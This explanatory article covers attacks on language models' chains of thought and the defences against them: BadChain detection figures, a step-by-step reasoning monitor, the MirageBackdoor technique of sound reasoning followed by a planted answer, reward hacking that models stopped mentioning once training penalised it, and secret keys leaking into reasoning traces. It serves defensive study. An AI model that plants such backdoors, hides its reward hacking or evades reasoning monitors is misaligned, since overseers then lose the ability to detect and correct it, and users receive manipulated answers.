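The table shows GPT-4's results on four multiple-choice benchmarks. The last column shows its results with a zero-shot prompt that simply asks for steps, judged by the same rules.

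| Benchmark | Attacks caught | False alarms | Attacks caught with a zero-shot request |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 86% | 19% | 30% |
| CSQA (question answering) | 92% | 16% | 14% |
| ARC (school science) | 95% | 3% | 38% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 91% | 57% | 19% |

The check is of little use on AQuA, where it flagged more than half of the clean questions. Reasoning often legitimately changes a model's answer, especially in mathematics, but the first rule flags every change. Li and colleagues suggest looking only for contradictions between the steps and the final answer. This would catch fewer attacks, but they argue that in the missed cases the model would have reasoned its way to the right answer.

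They also tested the check on BadChain, an attack that supplies reasoning leading to the attacker's answer, which leaves fewer contradictions to detect. With GPT-4o, the check caught 77% of these attacks on GSM8K and 52% on letter-joining. With Gemini, it caught 67% and 38%. It raised false alarms on at most 1% of clean questions, so an alarm was strong evidence of an attack. But it missed 23% to 62% of the attacks, so the absence of an alarm gave little assurance that a question was clean.

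### Checking each step as the model writes it

In *Beyond Content Safety*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) look for faults in the reasoning steps themselves. They call a chain safe if it has three properties. Task fidelity means the model works on the problem it was given, with all its conditions. Inferential validity means each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. Process integrity means the reasoning moves towards a solution without looping, wandering off or skipping necessary steps.

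They divide violations into six types, illustrated here with the apple problem from the first section, where 23 − 20 + 6 = 9.

| Property violated | Type of error | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Task fidelity | Misinterpretation | The model reads "buys 6" as "uses 6" and subtracts. |
| Inferential validity | Logical fallacy | "Lunch used most of the apples, so none can be left." |
| Inferential validity | Calculation error | 23 − 20 = 4, and 4 + 6 = 10. |
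| Process integrity | Reasoning loop | The model rechecks 23 − 20 = 3 without end. |
| Process integrity | Goal deviation | The model reaches 9, then multiplies it by 2.1. |
| Process integrity | Premature conclusion | The model answers 27 with no working. |

Three doctoral students marked the first bad step in 2,429 reasoning chains, some with ordinary mistakes and some produced under attack. Most ordinary mistakes were fallacies or miscalculations. Under the BadChain attack, 92% of the errors were goal deviations, and when answers were planted, 67% were premature conclusions. The type of error can therefore give an investigator a clue to its cause, though both types also occur without an attack.

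Wang and colleagues then had a second language model, called the monitor, read each step as the first model wrote it, together with the problem and all the earlier steps. When the monitor finds an error, it names the type of error, quotes the faulty words and stops the first model. It is instructed to ignore guesses and self-questioning, which are a normal part of long reasoning.

On 600 faulty chains, the monitor located the first bad step 92% of the time, compared with 74% for the best existing method tested. It did worst on logical fallacies, at 77%. It raised false alarms on 2.1% of the correct chains in one benchmark and 5.8% in another. It cut BadChain's success rate against DeepSeek-V3.2 from 89% to 0.5%, and the success rate of planted answers from 15% to zero.

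These success rates measure how often the attacker got the wrong answer they wanted. A low rate doesn't mean the user got the right answer, because the monitor works by stopping the model. Against OverThink, the attack that hides laborious decoy problems in documents, the monitor cut a small model's average output from 8,249 tokens to 16. That saves money, but 16 tokens are unlikely to include a useful answer. An attacker who only wants to disrupt a service could trigger the monitor on purpose, so the operator also needs a way to recover, such as retrying without the untrusted text.

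As with Magnet, most alarms would be false when attacks are rare. If one chain in a thousand is under attack, a monitor that wrongly flags 2.1% of the rest raises about 20 false alarms for each real attack.

Wang and colleagues tested the monitor against only four known attacks, the same four they had used to check their list of error types. They assume that the attacker can't reach the monitor directly. But the monitor reads the problem and the reasoning chain, and either could contain text written to mislead it.

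A false fact could also pass inspection. When the model in the school-trip example used a false coach price, its chain still had all three properties, but its answer was wrong.

### Sound steps and a wrong answer

An attacker who expects someone to read the reasoning steps can leave them unchanged and corrupt only the answer. *MirageBackdoor* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who trains a backdoor into an open-weight model and publishes it for others to download. When the trigger appears, the model reasons normally and then gives the attacker's answer. The trigger can be an everyday phrase, and similar phrases also activate the backdoor.

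This is hard to train because the answer is much shorter than the chain of thought, and models strongly tend to answer in line with their own reasoning. The researchers got around the problem by adding training text after the visible reply, where users never see it.

With 5% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded on average 92% to 96% of the time in four of the five models tested and 84% of the time in the fifth. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed close to normal or improved. Training one of the models further on clean data lowered the success rate by less than four percentage points.

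GPT-5 judged the models' reasoning on GSM8K to be sound about as often with the trigger as without it, and the difference was never much more than one point. A monitor that judges only the steps would therefore have almost nothing to detect. Three other checks on one small model, for unusual wording, activations during the chain and token probabilities, did no better. The activation check, for example, flagged 10.5% of the backdoored model's replies and 10.0% of a clean model's.

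Comparing the chain with the answer should still work, since the attack makes them disagree. Zeng and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 as the judge and got poor results:

| Dataset | Attacked replies flagged | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 62.3% | 53.9% |
| ECQA (commonsense) | 80.3% | 49.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5.7% | 5.3% |
| MathQA (multiple-choice mathematics) | 46.2% | 47.3% |
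| Average | 48.6% | 38.9% |

The judge clearly distinguished attacked replies from harmless ones only on ECQA. According to the paper's text, the check works well on structured mathematics, but these figures show the opposite.

The low detection rate on GSM8K is also hard to reconcile with the attack. All five models gave the attacker's number on at least 88% of the triggered GSM8K questions, so a sound chain should usually have ended in a different number from the answer. In the paper's example about the profit from renovating a house, the chain arrives at $75,000 and the model then answers $140,000. Ordinary software could detect this mismatch without understanding the reasoning. The low detection rate therefore suggests a weak judge more than an undetectable attack.

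The supposedly clean chain in that example also contains an error. The house rose in value by 150%, but the model calculated 150% of the repair costs instead of the purchase price. Zeng and colleagues cite the same misreading as the flaw that makes a rival attack detectable. Small models make such mistakes without any attacker, so a step monitor might flag the chain for a reason unrelated to the backdoor.

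A stricter check would recompute the answer from the reasoning. A program removes the stated answer and gives the question and the steps to a second model, which derives an answer from those steps. The program then compares the two answers. The second model should come from a different source, because a backdoored model might also fail when checking its own reasoning if the trigger is still in the input. The check would work less well on open-ended questions, where the same steps may support several answers.

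Zeng and colleagues object that comparing the chain with the answer is too slow and expensive for everyday use, since it can start only when the reply is complete. In their test on 1,300 GSM8K replies, the comparison added 31% to the running time, while monitoring the steps as they appeared added 12%. The comparison cost about $4.16, or roughly a third of a cent per reply. The delay may be annoying in a chatbot, but it is acceptable when checking a payment or a medical recommendation.

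Monitoring the reasoning steps and checking that they support the answer can each catch attacks the other misses. An attacker who manipulates the answer but leaves the steps clean creates a mismatch between them. Changing the steps to fit the answer removes that mismatch, but the step monitor can then detect the change. A developer who uses both checks still has to verify outside facts separately.

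### Training a model to hide its shortcuts

Training can also make a chain less informative, even when nobody intends it. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) studied reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. The coding agents often wrote down what they planned to do, and GPT-4o caught reward hacking much more reliably when it could read their chains of thought than when it saw only their actions and outputs.

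A developer might then want to penalise such plans in training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

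If the 26% increase applies to the hacks themselves, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11 to 46. Someone reading only the reasoning would have seen the number of hacks fall from 89 to 80 and thought the problem was shrinking.

In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them. The run was small and not part of any released model, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers can still use the reasoning to find bad behaviour, but should be wary of training the model to make it look cleaner.

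Some models can also control what their reasoning mentions when told to. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on CoTControl, a benchmark for this ability that did not exist when Google released the model. If a model can keep a topic out of its chain of thought for a tester, it might do the same for an attacker who manages to give it instructions.

### Why readers trust bad reasoning

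Reading a chain of thought may make people trust a wrong answer more. In *User Deception Using Chain of Thought Attack Methods on Large Language Models*, a bachelor's thesis at the Georgia Institute of Technology, Yu (2025) tested backdoored prompts on six datasets and ran a study with 12 people. Yu reports that the most effective triggers, ordinary phrases placed early in the prompt, also increased people's trust in incorrect answers.

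A sample of 12 is too small to show how common this is. If, for example, 9 of the 12 had trusted a wrong answer, the 95% confidence interval for the wider population would run from about 43% to 95%, so the true share could be a minority or nearly everyone. One or two unusual participants could also change the result noticeably.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) examines in more detail how this trust arises. Participants read flawed reasoning and reported whether they noticed an error, agreed with the model's answer and trusted the model. Agreeing with the answer influenced trust most, even when the reasoning was faulty. Participants who agreed more and trusted more found fewer errors. The study suggests that readers can overlook a missing step because they assume it was too obvious to write down.

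These are associations, so the cause could run in either direction. People may stop looking for errors because they agree with the answer, or they may agree because they missed an error. In both cases, high trust is a poor indicator of whether anyone has checked the reasoning.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) uses a design that separates trust from good judgement. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, so someone who accepted everything would be right only half the time. Participants lost $0.25 of their bonus for each misjudgement. The study randomly assigned people to one of five conditions, including one with the full reasoning trace and one with a summary. The comparison is relevant to many commercial services, which show users only a summary.

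An application that needs people to catch errors should therefore ask them for more than general approval. It could have reviewers solve the problem before seeing the model's answer, which takes longer but removes the temptation to agree with it. It could also show the source next to each value taken from a document, so that reviewers check the facts as well as the argument.

### What a trace gives away

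Showing the reasoning can also expose information that the final answer leaves out. Trend Micro's *Exploiting DeepSeek R1* gives an example in which the system prompt contained a secret access key and an instruction not to disclose it. The user did not ask for the key, and the model left it out of its answer, but copied it into its visible reasoning while working out how to build a web request.

A filter that reads only the final answer would miss this leak. The trace could expose a customer's medical details, a confidential document or the developer's own instructions in the same way, since the model may repeat anything in its context as it works. The trace can also show an attacker how a model weighed a request before refusing it, which could help the attacker rephrase the request.

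Model providers have a commercial reason for secrecy too. A trace contains much more detail about how to solve a problem than the answer does, so it is valuable training material for a rival. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (August 2026) explains that providers hide or summarise traces to prevent competitors from collecting them in bulk and to limit the exposure of sensitive or harmful reasoning. Returning the trace to customers in encrypted form also saves providers from storing it. The paper shows that hidden reasoning could still be recovered from commercial services.

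Encryption therefore can't be the only protection for a secret. A developer should keep passwords and access keys out of the model's context and let ordinary software add them when it makes a request. This protects them even if someone can read the trace.

### Who should be able to read it

The same secrecy makes it harder for customers to detect attacks. Wang and colleagues note that their monitor needs the raw chain as the model writes it, so a customer can't use it with a service that returns only a summary or an answer. A summary may leave out the step that went wrong. Asking a reasoning model to explain itself in its reply doesn't solve this, because the explanation is new text and may differ from the hidden chain.

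Providers can read the raw chain, so they could run the monitor themselves and send customers only its verdict. This would protect most of the trace's content and reveal some attacks that customers can't see now. But customers would have to trust the provider's results, and an attacker could keep adjusting a prompt until the monitor stopped flagging it. Independent auditors with access to a sample of traces could test the provider's claims. The provider would then need to store those traces securely, along with any private data in them.

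The case for hiding traces from the public is stronger than for hiding them from everyone outside the company. An anonymous user gains little security from reading a trace, and could misuse it. A hospital or bank that acts on the model's answers needs to investigate mistakes, and a contract can limit how it uses the trace.

A customer without access to the chain can still give the question to a model from another provider and compare the answers. This would catch a backdoor that only one of the models has, but not a false document that both read. A customer who needs a full record of the reasoning can run an open-weight model and keep every token. They have to protect that record themselves, and they risk downloading a poisoned model, which is how an attack like MirageBackdoor would reach them.
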